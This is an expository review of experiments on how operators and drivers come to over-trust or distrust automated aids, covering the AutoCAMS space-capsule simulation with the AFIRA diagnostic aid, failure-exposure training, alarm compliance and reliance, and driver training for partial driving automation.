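The simulation, AutoCAMS, represents the life-support system of a space capsule, which keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set limits. It runs by itself until something breaks, such as a valve or a sensor. An aid named AFIRA (Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent) then helps the operator to deal with the fault. In the version that Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), describe, a fault unfolds like this:

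1. A master alarm comes on, and the operator clicks an icon to acknowledge it.
2. AFIRA displays a diagnosis, such as a leaking valve, and a list of actions for dealing with it.
3. The operator can test the diagnosis against raw data, which consist of tank levels, gas flows and graphs of the past four minutes. The data are normally hidden. A click on an item displays it for 10 seconds.
4. The operator orders a repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, and in the meantime the operator has to control the faulty subsystem by hand.
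5. If the order was right, the system goes back to running itself. If it was wrong, the fault remains, and the operator has to find the real one without the aid.

Throughout the session, the operator also has to record a reading once a minute and click on a connection symbol whenever it appears. These side tasks compete for the operator's attention, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency arises under such competition.

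Two features of AutoCAMS make it useful for studying exposure to failure. It hides each reading until the operator opens it, so the computer can log every reading the operator checks. On an ordinary display, researchers would have to infer checking from eye movements. Also, a trainee who accepts a false diagnosis learns about a minute later that it was wrong, because the fault is still there. Without such feedback, participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues kept accepting advice from a model that was always wrong.

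Participants also spend a first session of about four hours learning to identify and manage the faults without the aid. If they later accept a false diagnosis, they usually had the data and the training to reject it.

### How the researchers score verification

The Berlin group worked out in advance which readings bear on each diagnosis. They then counted how many of those readings an operator opened after the alarm and before ordering a repair:

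verification score = relevant readings opened / all relevant readings

An operator's score is the share of relevant readings they open when checking a diagnosis, so opening three of four scores 0.75. The group treats a low score as complacency, which lets them measure complacency while the aid is still right and nobody has made an error. This avoids the circularity that Merritt and colleagues object to.

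In their 2012 paper, Manzey and colleagues also counted a stricter set of *necessary* readings, the ones an operator must see to confirm a diagnosis beyond doubt. The simplest faults have two necessary readings, and harder ones have three or four. For the hardest, the operator has to open two readings and intervene in the system twice to see how it reacts. The necessary readings are only some of the relevant ones, so scores on the two scales aren't directly comparable.

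An operator can score high without having grounds for the decision. If the true fault and the wrong diagnosis differ in only one reading, an operator who opens only the other three scores 0.75 but has no more reason to reject the diagnosis than someone who scored 0. The score also doesn't measure whether the operator understood what was on the screen.

A low score is ambiguous too, because the scale treats complete checking as ideal, however reliable the aid is. In one experiment, the aid was wrong once in 19 diagnoses and a wrong repair took only 60 seconds, so a student who wanted to finish quickly could reasonably have checked nothing. A wrong repair in a real capsule could kill people, and the researchers had told the students to check, but a student who scored 0.6 may have disobeyed that instruction without misjudging the aid.

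### The experiment with false diagnoses

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used this score to test failure exposure on 24 people. During training, some received false diagnoses from the aid, while the others were only told that it could fail. The experiment compares failure exposure with a warning, which is more informative than comparing it with no preparation.

In the test that followed, people who had experienced false diagnoses checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard about failures, and the difference was statistically significant. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey concluded that exposing people to failures is a suitable way to reduce complacency, although it might not eliminate it.

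The effect of failure exposure on decisions is much less certain. Manzey and colleagues report that five of the 24 participants (21%) followed the aid when it gave a false diagnosis in the test. These five had generally tended to accept the aid's diagnoses without checking them properly, and few participants who checked everything necessary made the error. This does not establish that failure exposure reduces errors by leading people to check more.

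That may well be true, but five errors are too few to establish it. If there were 12 people in each group, the difference between groups would be statistically significant only if all five errors occurred in one of them (p ≈ 0.04, compared with p ≈ 0.32 for a four-to-one split). The link between checking and errors also comes from comparing people who chose to check with people who didn't. Those who checked may have understood the system better and caught the error for that reason. So the experiment is fairly good evidence that exposure increases checking, but provides little evidence about whether it prevents wrong decisions.

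It is also unclear whether exposure to false diagnoses works by changing what trainees believe about the aid. A trainee who meets a false diagnosis learns that the aid errs, but also practises noticing when a diagnosis doesn't fit the data and finding the real fault alone. That practice might improve checking even in someone who never thought the aid was infallible. Researchers could separate the two effects by having another group practise on the same false diagnoses, attributed to a human colleague. That group would gain the skill without learning anything about the aid.

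A 2006 conference paper by the same three researchers probably describes the same 24 people as the 2008 article, so it is safest to count the two as one experiment. In their summary of the 2006 paper, Bahner and colleagues describe the same comparison, kind of failure and result as in the 2008 article. When Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey listed the group's experiments on the link between complacency and automation bias in *Misuse of automation* (2010), they cited the 2008 article but not the 2006 paper.

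### A test by another group

Jürgen Sauer, Alain Chavaillaz and David Wastell published another test in the journal *Ergonomics* in 2016. The experiment did not come from the Berlin group, although Sauer and Wastell had helped create the 1990s simulation from which AutoCAMS was developed. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours in a simulated process-control task with an automatic system for repairing faults. The system worked perfectly for some trainees, detected faults but misdiagnosed them for others, and failed to detect faults for the rest. A week later, everyone worked with the system for three hours, during which it misdiagnosed one fault and missed another.

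The training had an effect, but people who had trained with faults the system missed were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis. This makes sense if every diagnosis they had seen in training was correct, because they would have learned to worry when the system was silent and to trust it when it reported something.

In this experiment, as in the Berlin one, the failures people met in training affected how they used the aid later. The experiment is weaker support for the claim that false diagnoses in training protect people from false diagnoses afterwards. The most important test of this claim is to compare people trained with misdiagnoses to people trained with a perfect system. In their abstract, Sauer and his co-authors don't mention any advantage for the first group, and say only that experiencing failures in training has "some consequences".

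The training also left the three groups with different levels of trust in the system, but these differences disappeared during the test, when everyone saw the same system make the same mistakes. Trust ratings taken straight after training therefore poorly predict how much people will trust the system after a few hours of use.

Wrong diagnoses caused far more errors in the test than missed faults did. Skitka's students likewise made more commission errors than omission errors. If wrong advice is the more dangerous kind of failure, trainers with little time should probably simulate it first.

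*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) lists exposure to failures, along with prompts to verify and training about the bias, among remedies for automation bias that have had little success so far. That seems too harsh about checking, which did improve in the Berlin experiment. It is fairer about wrong decisions, since neither experiment clearly shows that exposure to wrong diagnoses makes people less likely to follow the next wrong one. The paper also notes that some people look at the evidence against the aid and follow the aid anyway, a problem that better checking can't solve.

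### Looking without seeing

In the first of two experiments in their 2012 paper, Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students on AutoCAMS. Fourteen worked without an aid. The other 42 used one of three versions of an aid called AFIRA, which either only diagnosed faults, also listed the necessary actions, or also carried out those actions once the student had confirmed the diagnosis. The aid was always right during practice, but the researchers told these students that it was not perfectly reliable and warned them to check its diagnoses. AFIRA then gave 18 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

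The students took the warning seriously. During the run of correct diagnoses, they opened an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings (counting the interventions that the hardest faults required). They were a little less thorough when checking took more work, averaging 97.6% for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. On the hardest faults, students whose aid carried out the repair were the most likely to leave a check unfinished. Most of them opened the readings but skipped the interventions.

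Even so, 18 of the 42 students with an aid (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid identified the fault correctly, so it wasn't especially difficult. How much of the work the aid automated made little difference. The wrong diagnosis misled six of the 14 students whose aid only diagnosed faults, seven of those whose aid also listed actions, and five of those whose aid carried them out.

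Of the 18 students who went wrong, seven hadn't completed the check. The other 11 had opened all the data they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong.

If training had persuaded every student to open all the necessary readings but had changed nothing else, it could have prevented at most seven of the 18 errors, reducing the proportion of students who followed the wrong diagnosis from 43% to 26%. The real improvement would probably have been smaller, because some of those seven students would presumably have missed the problem even after opening the remaining readings.

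Students who caught the error had not opened a significantly larger share of the necessary readings than students who missed it. This seems to contradict the results of an experiment on missed alarms that Bahner and colleagues ran with 23 students. When the aid in that experiment finally gave a false diagnosis, the students who rejected it had opened an average of 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. About 80% of the students who followed the false diagnosis had not finished checking it.

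The two results are compatible, because the students in the 2012 experiment hardly varied in how much they checked. Checking can explain much of the difference in people's errors when some check half of the data and others nearly all of it, but if almost everybody checks almost everything, the difference must have another cause. Failure exposure is therefore likely to prevent more errors among people who check little to begin with.

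The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it spent about as long as before. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students who missed it looked at the readings without taking them in. They compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. On this account, these students kept checking as they had been taught, but checking had become routine and no longer involved much thought.

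The researchers considered two other explanations. The students probably did not misunderstand the readings, since they were well trained and the data clearly contradicted the diagnosis. They also probably did not notice the contradiction and decide to believe the aid anyway, since they would presumably have hesitated, and their times show no sign of it.

The timing evidence is weaker than it looks, though. People naturally stop to think when they notice that a reading doesn't fit, so the extra time may be a result of noticing the error rather than a sign of closer attention beforehand. While the aid was right, the students who later caught the error spent no longer on each reading than those who later missed it.

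Manzey and colleagues considered their first experiment inconclusive. In the second, which was mainly about how the effects of a failure develop over time, they stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Five students had opened all the necessary readings and still followed the aid. Four of them couldn't correctly report what they had looked at, and three of those four said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. Only the fifth knew about the contradictory data, and he couldn't clearly explain why he had followed the aid. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four couldn't recall everything they had checked.

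This is better evidence of looking without seeing, but it comes from very few people, and the students answered after making their decisions. Some may have briefly noticed the low nitrogen flow, then misremembered it as normal once they had accepted the diagnosis. The pilots who "remembered" instrument cues that had not been there may have made a similar mistake.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak and strong forms of automation bias. Looking without seeing lies somewhere between the two, since the person consults the evidence but never becomes aware that it conflicts with the aid's advice. Only telling trainees to open more data won't help them much. It might help to have them state what a reading should be if the aid is right before they open it, so that a mismatch is harder to overlook, but none of these experiments tested that.

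The aid was still useful despite the commission errors. Students with an aid correctly diagnosed nearly all of the 18 other faults, compared with about 91% for students without one. Over all 19 faults, including the one the aid got wrong, the aided students were right about 98% of the time. In this experiment, a student who responded to the failure by ignoring the aid altogether would probably have made more mistakes.

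### Small samples and familiar failures

An experiment with 12 people in each of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is very large, about 1.2 standard deviations. If the true effect of failure exposure on checking is smaller, such an experiment will often miss it, and significant results will tend to exaggerate it. We can therefore be more confident in the direction of the Berlin result than in its size. The 2016 experiment was only slightly more likely to detect a modest benefit, since it had 15 people in each group if it divided them equally.

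Results also varied a great deal between experiments that used much the same task. Reichenbach and colleagues report that the proportion of participants who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 20% to 75% across the group's earlier studies. The reason isn't obvious, since all the participants were novices trained by the same laboratory. The effect of training can therefore be judged only by comparing trained and untrained groups within the same experiment.

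Using students could bias the results in either direction. Manzey and colleagues think engineering students are fairly similar to the people who would operate such systems. But experienced operators have more to lose and know their equipment better, so they might already check carefully, leaving less for training to improve. They might also have seen the automation work properly thousands of times, and a few staged failures may do little to change an expectation formed over years.

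The failures in training were also very similar to those in the test. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed people to false diagnoses from an aid during training, then tested them with a false diagnosis from the same aid in the same simulation. The trainees may have learned something general about machines, or only that this program sometimes gets a diagnosis wrong. They may also have guessed the purpose of the experiment. Someone who has just caught a researcher planting errors has good reason to expect another, unlike an employee on an ordinary workday.

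If training prepares operators only for the kinds of failure they have already experienced, trainers have to anticipate the failures operators will face. In the 2016 experiment, trainees who had only experienced the system missing faults were not ready when the same system gave a wrong diagnosis.

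## Which kinds of failure change which habits

Trainers can't stage every failure an aid might produce. They wouldn't have to if trainees who experienced one kind of failure became more careful with the aid in general. Bahner and colleagues tested whether this happens in their experiment on missed alarms, which used the simulated space capsule and its diagnostic aid, AFIRA.

### Training with missed alarms

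The researchers recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who hadn't followed the procedure for detecting faults. They warned all the students that AFIRA could fail and told them to cross-check it. The students then practised for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. For half of the students, AFIRA announced and correctly diagnosed all ten faults. For the other half, it gave no alarm for two faults and handled the other eight correctly. Students had to record each fault, and the experimenter told them every 20 minutes how well they had done, so that they would notice the missed alarms.

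In the 100-minute test that followed, AFIRA dealt correctly with nine faults, missed the tenth, dealt correctly with two more, missed the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

Bahner and colleagues measured how closely the students watched the capsule while AFIRA was silent. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, students who had trained with missed alarms opened an average of 19.1 readings a minute, about a third more than the 14.4 opened by students who had only heard the warning. The difference was only just statistically significant.

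At the first missed alarm in the test, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning made an omission error, meaning they did not react before a reading left its target range. Only 18% of the students who had trained with missed alarms did so. These percentages fit eight of 10 students and two of 11, so two of the 23 students seem to be left out. Even in such small groups, chance would rarely produce so large a gap (p ≈ 0.009). Failure exposure evidently prevented errors in this experiment, whereas the Berlin experiment on false diagnoses had too few errors to show whether it prevented any.

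How it did so is less clear. Students who caught the first missed fault had not opened significantly more readings in quiet periods than students who overlooked it, so opening more readings may not be the main reason. The trained students had also practised finding a fault without an alarm, and may have learned to recognise one, for example by noticing a drifting reading.

By the second missed alarm, the groups no longer differed much. The omission rate was 18% among the students who had trained with missed alarms and 22% among the others (apparently two of 11 and two of nine). Most likely, the second group learned from the first missed alarm in the test what the first group had learned in training. The later fault might instead have been easier to spot, but the first group did no better on it than on the earlier one, although they had little room to improve.

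The students who had only heard the warning learned the lesson anyway, but only after overlooking one fault in a simulated life-support system. That mistake was harmless in the simulation but could kill the crew of a real capsule. The benefit of this kind of training therefore depends on how much harm the first failure on the job would do and whether the operator would notice it, because operators learn nothing from an overlooked fault that does no visible harm.

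### No extra care with diagnoses

The students who had trained with missed alarms were no more careful about AFIRA's diagnoses than the others. On average, students opened about 60% of the relevant readings before ordering a repair, and the two groups did not differ. When AFIRA finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, a nearly equal share of each group. AFIRA had missed a fault immediately before, and another three faults earlier.

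With 23 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement in checking. But if caution about alarms did carry over to diagnoses, it was too little to protect most of the students.

The Berlin group's earlier experiment had the opposite result. Students who had met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't look at more readings while AFIRA was silent. Bahner and colleagues treat that second finding as exploratory because they found it by going back through the data. Still, in both experiments students seem to have changed only the habit that had caused them problems. The 2016 experiment by Sauer and his co-authors fits this pattern.

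The two habits also seemed unrelated within individuals. Students who followed the wrong diagnosis had watched the capsule at least as closely in quiet periods as the other students, and they had not made more omission errors. If general carelessness explained the errors, we would expect the same students to make both kinds, although a weak link could go undetected in a sample this small.

The students may have had good reason to learn such a narrow lesson. Those who had trained with missed alarms had seen AFIRA make 19 diagnoses, all correct, before it made a wrong one. The rule from the earlier Bayesian illustration, (errors seen + 1) / (outputs seen + 2), gives an expected error rate for diagnoses of 1/21, or about 5%. A student who counted all of AFIRA's mistakes together would have counted four missed alarms in 23 faults, giving 5/25, or 20%. Whether experience of one kind of failure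 leads to general caution depends on whether people count each kind separately or all mistakes together.

### Compliance with alarms and reliance on silence

Bahner and colleagues compare their result to Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance means acting on an alarm when it sounds. Reliance, in Meyer's narrow sense, means taking no precautions while the alarm is silent. For example, people comply with a smoke detector when they leave the house because it went off, and rely on it when they go to sleep because it hasn't.

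How far people should comply depends on the chance that an alarm is genuine. How far they should rely on silence depends on the chance that silence hides a fault. Suppose that a fault occurs in a proportion *b* of all periods, that the alarm sounds for a proportion *h* of the faults, and that it also sounds in a proportion *f* of the periods without one. By Bayes' rule,

chance that an alarm is genuine = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

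chance that silence hides a fault = (1 − *h*)*b* / ((1 − *h*)*b* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *b*))

If faults occur in 10% of periods, three invented alarms compare as follows:

| Alarm | Chance that an alarm is genuine | Chance that silence hides a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 20% of faults, false alarms in 5% of fault-free periods | 64% | 2.3% |
| Same, but misses 40% of faults | 57% | 4.5% |
| Same as the first, but false alarms in 20% of fault-free periods | 31% | 2.7% |

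Doubling the misses nearly doubles the chance that there is a problem when no alarm sounds, but makes an alarm only slightly less likely to be correct. Quadrupling the false alarms halves the chance that an alarm is correct and hardly affects the risk when no alarm sounds. A rational user who discovered one of these weaknesses would therefore change mainly one habit, much as the Berlin students did.

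People don't always keep the two responses apart. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked 32 students to track a moving target with a joystick while checking whether a gauge had left its safe range. Half of the 80 test trials contained a fault. One group had no aid, and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid missed 32 of the 40 faults but never gave a false alarm. The fourth group's aid gave 32 false alarms but never missed a fault. The researchers told students in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

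Students tracked the target less well while looking at the gauge, so the researchers treated tracking errors before any alarm as a sign that students were not relying on the aid's silence. Tracking was worse with either imperfect aid than with no aid. But students with the miss-prone aid still accepted all of its alarms, so misses reduced only their reliance. Students with the aid that gave false alarms agreed with only 35% of those false alarms. They also tracked the target much worse than students with a perfect aid, even though their aid's silence always meant that nothing was wrong. False alarms apparently reduced both compliance and reliance.

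The poor tracking may have a simpler explanation. The aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so students knew they would almost certainly have to inspect the gauge within seconds. Looking at it early may have been sensible preparation rather than a sign that they distrusted the aid's silence.

A false diagnosis also differs from a false alarm. When AFIRA misdiagnoses a fault, the fault is real, so the operator is right to respond to the alarm but wrong to order the recommended repair. Neither Berlin experiment included false alarms, so they don't show whether experiencing false alarms in training would make people more cautious in general.

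### When distrust spreads

Other research suggests that distrust does spread from one part of a machine to another. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, asked people to run a simulated process plant and rate their trust in its automation. When people had reason to distrust one function of an automatic component, they also trusted another function of that component less. Their distrust did not spread to an independent component in the plant or to other systems.

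AFIRA's alarms and diagnoses are two functions of one aid, so by analogy the Berlin students should have distrusted both. One possible reason they didn't seem to is that the functions in the earlier plant, which pasteurised milk, were more closely connected. There, the researchers varied how accurately a pump followed instructions and how accurately its display showed the flow. An operator who can't trust the display can't easily confirm that the pump is following instructions, and so has good reason to doubt both. Also, Muir and Moray's finding about how distrust spreads concerns trust ratings, whereas the Berlin group recorded which readings people opened. The Berlin students might have trusted AFIRA less overall without doing more to check its diagnoses.

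Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, replicated the pasteurising plant experiment with 12 students, but three crashed the plant, leaving nine in the analysis. An erratic display reduced overall trust in the pump from about 83 to 75 out of 100. But when students rated the pump's control and its display separately, neither rating changed significantly. Nine people are too few to show whether distrust of one had spread to the other.

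Distrust of one device can spread to others, an effect researchers call system-wide trust. In Keller and Rice's *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2009), 36 people flew a simulated drone while monitoring two gauges, each with its own aid, and seemed to form a single estimate of reliability for both aids. In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (2013), participants monitored eight gauges with eight aids, seven of them perfect and one 70% reliable. Errors by the faulty aid still changed how participants responded to the other seven. False alarms spread more distrust than misses did and affected both compliance and reliance.

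In *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) found a similar effect in imagined situations. They asked 94 people to picture a flight, and told some of them that the oxygen masks had dropped because of an automation failure. They asked another 120 people to picture driving a rental car, and told some of them that the low-fuel light was faulty. Those who read about a failure also reported less trust in unrelated devices, such as the landing gear or the brakes. People who said they felt more negative when automation fails lost more trust in these unaffected devices. However, the main statistical tests combine the broken device with the working ones, so they don't show how much trust in the working devices fell.

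These respondents had no information about the other devices, and a passenger may reasonably suspect that an airline with faulty masks neglects its other equipment. Whether distrust *should* spread depends on whether the failures have a common cause. Suppose a user thinks an aid has a 90% chance of being well built, with each function erring 1% of the time, and a 10% chance of being badly built, with each function erring 20% of the time. The user expects 2.9% of its diagnoses to be wrong. One missed alarm raises the chance that the aid is badly built to 69% and the expected error rate for diagnoses to 14%. If the quality of the alarm and the quality of the diagnoses are unrelated, the expected rate stays at 2.9%.

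The distrust in the eight-gauge experiment is harder to justify by a common cause, since participants could see the other aids perform perfectly. Perhaps they couldn't keep track of eight similar aids, but making devices look different doesn't seem to be enough to stop distrust from spreading. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes an experiment in which distrust spread among four drones even when they differed in colour, size and wing shape, and another in which feedback on each component's performance reduced the spread but didn't stop it.

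Lopez and colleagues tried giving each component its own voice. Their 82 students controlled the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through voice assistants. After 12 trials without errors, the living room lights became 60% reliable, while the other rooms stayed at 100%. With a separate assistant for each room, trust fell only for the living room, from 45 to 24 out of 100. With one assistant for the whole house, trust fell from 47 to 21 for the living room but rose from about 46 to 65 for the other rooms.

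The researchers count this rise as system-wide trust because trust in the other components changed when one failed. But trust in those components rose, so distrust did not spread. Students may have thought better of the working rooms by comparison, or learned over 48 more trials that those rooms worked. The number of voices had no significant effect on how often students used the automation in each room.

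Lopez and colleagues point out that many of the experiments in which distrust spread imposed time limits, a difficult main task or a second task, which leave people little opportunity to judge each component. This can't fully explain why distrust spread in some experiments and not in others, because the Berlin students had side tasks too. Experience may matter more. Most experiments on system-wide trust gave novices a short time with the system, whereas Lee and Moray's participants in the 1990s returned for several sessions and kept their trust in a faulty subsystem separate from their trust in the others. The Berlin students had also learned to manage the capsule's faults before they encountered AFIRA. People who know a system well may be better at judging its parts separately. If so, well-trained operators are the least likely to become generally cautious after one kind of failure.

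General distrust would be a poor substitute for careful checking. Lopez and colleagues report that when people distrusted reliable components, they checked more but responded more slowly and performed worse, which is a step towards rejecting a good aid. Bahner and colleagues therefore regard their students' ability to distinguish AFIRA's functions as desirable, even though it makes training harder.

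### Wrong advice and missing advice

Failures also differ in how much harm they do. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared wrong advice with missing advice in a process-control simulation. Participants first worked through several trials with a perfect aid, so that they came to depend on it. Then, without warning, the aid either disappeared or gave wrong advice. A third group worked without an aid throughout.

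Participants whose aid had disappeared took longer over the diagnosis and were somewhat less accurate. Those who received wrong advice lost much more accuracy. People who notice that they have no advice can fall back on their own skills, but people given a wrong answer may see no need to. In earlier research on decision aids, people had not expected the two kinds of failure equally. This comparison is fairer because it looks at the first failure in both groups.

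Studies of simple alarms have had similar results, with false alarms usually causing more trouble than misses. But in the Berlin experiment, 80% of students who had only heard the warning overlooked the first miss. Missing advice is probably much less dangerous when people already know there is a problem to diagnose than when an alarm fails to go off, because then they may not know to look for one.

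### Errors on easy and hard tasks

An aid may make an error that its user would never have made. In 2006, Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson reported two experiments in which people searched for targets with an imperfect aid. People whose aid erred on trials they found easy trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials than people whose aid erred only on difficult ones. As a result, they performed worse overall. They seem to have inferred that a machine that fails at something easy must be bad at harder things too.

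That inference works fairly well for people but often fails for machines. Language models that can summarise vast amounts of text have miscounted the letters in common words. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether such errors put people off a generative AI tool. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The tool failed once, three times or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants guessed the outcome of each attempt before seeing it, and afterwards saw a summary of the results.

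Next, participants bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The researchers drew a random price each time, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best to bid what they think the chance is worth. If they expect success with probability *q* and don't mind risk, that is 50*q* cents, so their bids can be converted into expected success rates:

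| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Expected success rate implied by the bid | Success rate seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 54% | 90% |
| 3 | 24 cents | 48% | 70% |
| 5 | 21 cents | 42% | 50% |

The conversion is rough because participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their ability to do so, and because many people dislike risking money. Still, participants clearly bid less when they had seen more errors, though the reduction was much smaller than the difference in success rates would justify.

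The difficulty of the failed tasks made no significant difference to participants' bids, which averaged 23 cents after errors on easy tasks and 25 cents after errors on hard ones. Errors on easy tasks did have a slightly worse effect on how useful participants expected AI to be for them, so these errors may affect opinions more than use. Anthis and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which people judged a system less accurate when it failed at tasks they considered easy.

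The exception was people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, who bid less after five errors if the errors had been on easy tasks. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, but it remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Perhaps people who follow AI have already learned that it can fail at simple things, so another example doesn't surprise them. Most of the participants in the 2006 experiments presumably had no such experience.

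Differences between the tasks may also explain the conflicting results. Anthis and colleagues made all the errors obvious, whereas people searching for targets with an aid notice its misses more readily when the targets are easy. Easy errors may therefore reduce trust partly because people notice more of them. The bids were also averaged over eight new diagrams, from simple to complex, so they can't show whether people bid less only for the kind of diagram on which they had seen the tool fail, which would have been the most useful finding.

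### Choosing failures for training

Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of each of an aid's functions. This is practical for an aid like AFIRA, which has only a few functions, but it takes time. Two missed alarms and two false diagnoses among ten faults would make the aid wrong 40% of the time, and trainees might conclude that it was useless. To include the same four failures at an error rate of 5%, trainers would need 80 faults, which would take eight hours instead of one at the pace of the Berlin training. Trainers could save time by telling trainees that failures are more frequent in training than on the job, but the Berlin experiments didn't test whether trainees adjust for this.

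If there isn't time for every failure, a reasonable priority for each one is

frequency on the job × harm per error × reduction in errors from training.

Wrong advice is more dangerous than a missed alarm, but there is better evidence that training reduces errors when alarms are missed. Training lowered omission errors at the first miss by 62 percentage points, and nobody has shown a comparable reduction for wrong diagnoses. A trainer who neglected missed alarms to focus on the greater danger might give up a known benefit for an uncertain one.

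How hard an error is to detect also matters. Trainees can reject an absurd diagnosis without looking at the readings, so it may lower their opinion of the aid without giving them practice in checking it. They also learn little about checking from an error that no available data could reveal. A plausible diagnosis that the readings contradict should be more useful, because trainees can catch it only by checking the readings, as their job requires.

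## Failure training for drivers, clinicians and users of AI advice

The Berlin students could look up tank levels and gas flows before they ordered a repair, but a driver whose car fails to detect a stopped truck has only a few seconds to notice and brake. Driving automation also acts without the driver's approval, so it isn't a decision aid in the strict sense. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, while lane-keeping assistance helps steer. A car that controls both speed and steering has Level 2 automation, which the driver must supervise constantly. If the automation misses something and the driver doesn't step in, the driver has made something close to an omission error.

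### Reading about limits and running into them

Drivers can read about a system's limits in the owner's manual or discover them on the road. Beggiato and Krems examined both in a simulator experiment published in 2013, which Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes in more detail. The 51 participants drove the same 56 km of highway three times within six weeks, using the same adaptive cruise control. Beforehand, a third of them read a correct description of the system, a third read an idealised description that left out the problems they would meet, and a third read one that added problems that never occurred.

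During each drive, participants also worked on a visually demanding side task. Their completion rate served as a measure of alertness, on the assumption that drivers who expect trouble leave such a task alone. Drivers who had read the correct description worked more slowly on the task in situations the cruise control might not handle. Drivers who had read the idealised description did so only after the system had failed once.

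Both groups experienced the same failures, but trust rose steadily among the drivers who had read about them, while it fell and did not recover among those who hadn't. In the earlier Bayesian illustration, every failure raises the expected error rate, but that model uses a single rate for all conditions. A driver who already expects the system to fail in a particular situation learns little when it does, and can still gain trust in it when it performs well elsewhere.

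Written information worked better here than Skitka's warnings, probably because the description named specific problems and drivers could see the relevant situations coming. But the experiment measured attention to a side task, and drivers who look up soon enough may still not brake in time.

### Practising the decision to take over

In *Training to Improve Drivers' Behavior When Partial Driving Automation Fails*, Ebadi and Roberts (2020) measured whether drivers took control. They randomly assigned 36 people, mostly in their early twenties, to three kinds of preparation. One group read the parts of an owner's manual that covered the system's limits, knowing that a multiple-choice test would follow. A placebo group learned about unrelated features, such as parking sensors. The third group did a computer exercise based on a method called 3M (mistakes, mentoring, mastery).

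The exercise showed trainees 14 traffic scenes, each as seven still images from the driver's seat, with two seconds per image. Trainees had to click a button if they thought they should take over from the car, and a takeover was necessary in half of the scenes. Those who missed a necessary takeover got a message explaining why they should have acted, then tried again. Those who clicked correctly had to give their reason, and learned the right one if theirs was wrong.

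Everyone then drove a simulated Level 2 car through seven situations that it couldn't handle and three harmless ones. After each situation, they filled in a questionnaire about how well they had understood it and how demanding it had been.

| Preparation | Took control in time | Average awareness score |
|---|---|---|
| 3M exercise | 91.7% | 22.0 |
| Owner's manual | 27.0% | 15.2 |
| Placebo | 23.7% | 10.8 |

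If the groups were equal in size, drivers who had done the exercise took over about 77 times out of 84. Those who had read the manual took over about 23 times, only three more than the placebo group, even though they had answered questions about the manual the same day.

The gap is too large to dismiss, but the test closely resembled the exercise and came immediately after it. Both included a construction zone and an oversized truck sticking out into the driver's lane, and Ebadi and Roberts describe these scenes in the same words for the exercise and the test. The trained drivers may have learned to recognise a handful of scenes, and might have done much worse in an unfamiliar one.

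It's also unclear whether the trained drivers took over too often. Ebadi and Roberts conclude that the exercise didn't make drivers oversensitive, but they base this on a sentence with a double negative. It literally means that every trained driver took over in the harmless situations, which is presumably the opposite of what Ebadi and Roberts meant.

Unlike participants exposed to failures in the Berlin experiments, these trainees never used a system that failed. They looked at pictures and experienced their own mistakes. *Evaluation of a 3M (mistakes, mentoring, and mastery) training program* (Roberts, Hanson and colleagues, 2024), which appears to cover the same 36 drivers, reports that the exercise also improved trust in the automation. If so, it made drivers step in more often without lowering their trust in the automation.

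### Better knowledge without better decisions

Larger experiments have been less encouraging. *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025), written for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, reports two experiments that each trained 60 drivers and tested them in a simulator. In the first, everyone took a basic course on what the systems do and where they fail. Some also answered questions and got feedback, and others learned about topics such as distraction and misplaced trust. The second experiment compared videos with training in a real car, and passive demonstrations with practice.

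Every kind of training improved drivers' knowledge, and feedback improved it most. But Zhang, Kim and Brennan found no evidence that any of the training significantly improved drivers' decisions about switching the systems off where they wouldn't work reliably. The first experiment had no untrained group, so the basic course may have helped everyone equally. Still, the drivers given feedback, who gained the most knowledge, didn't clearly make better decisions.

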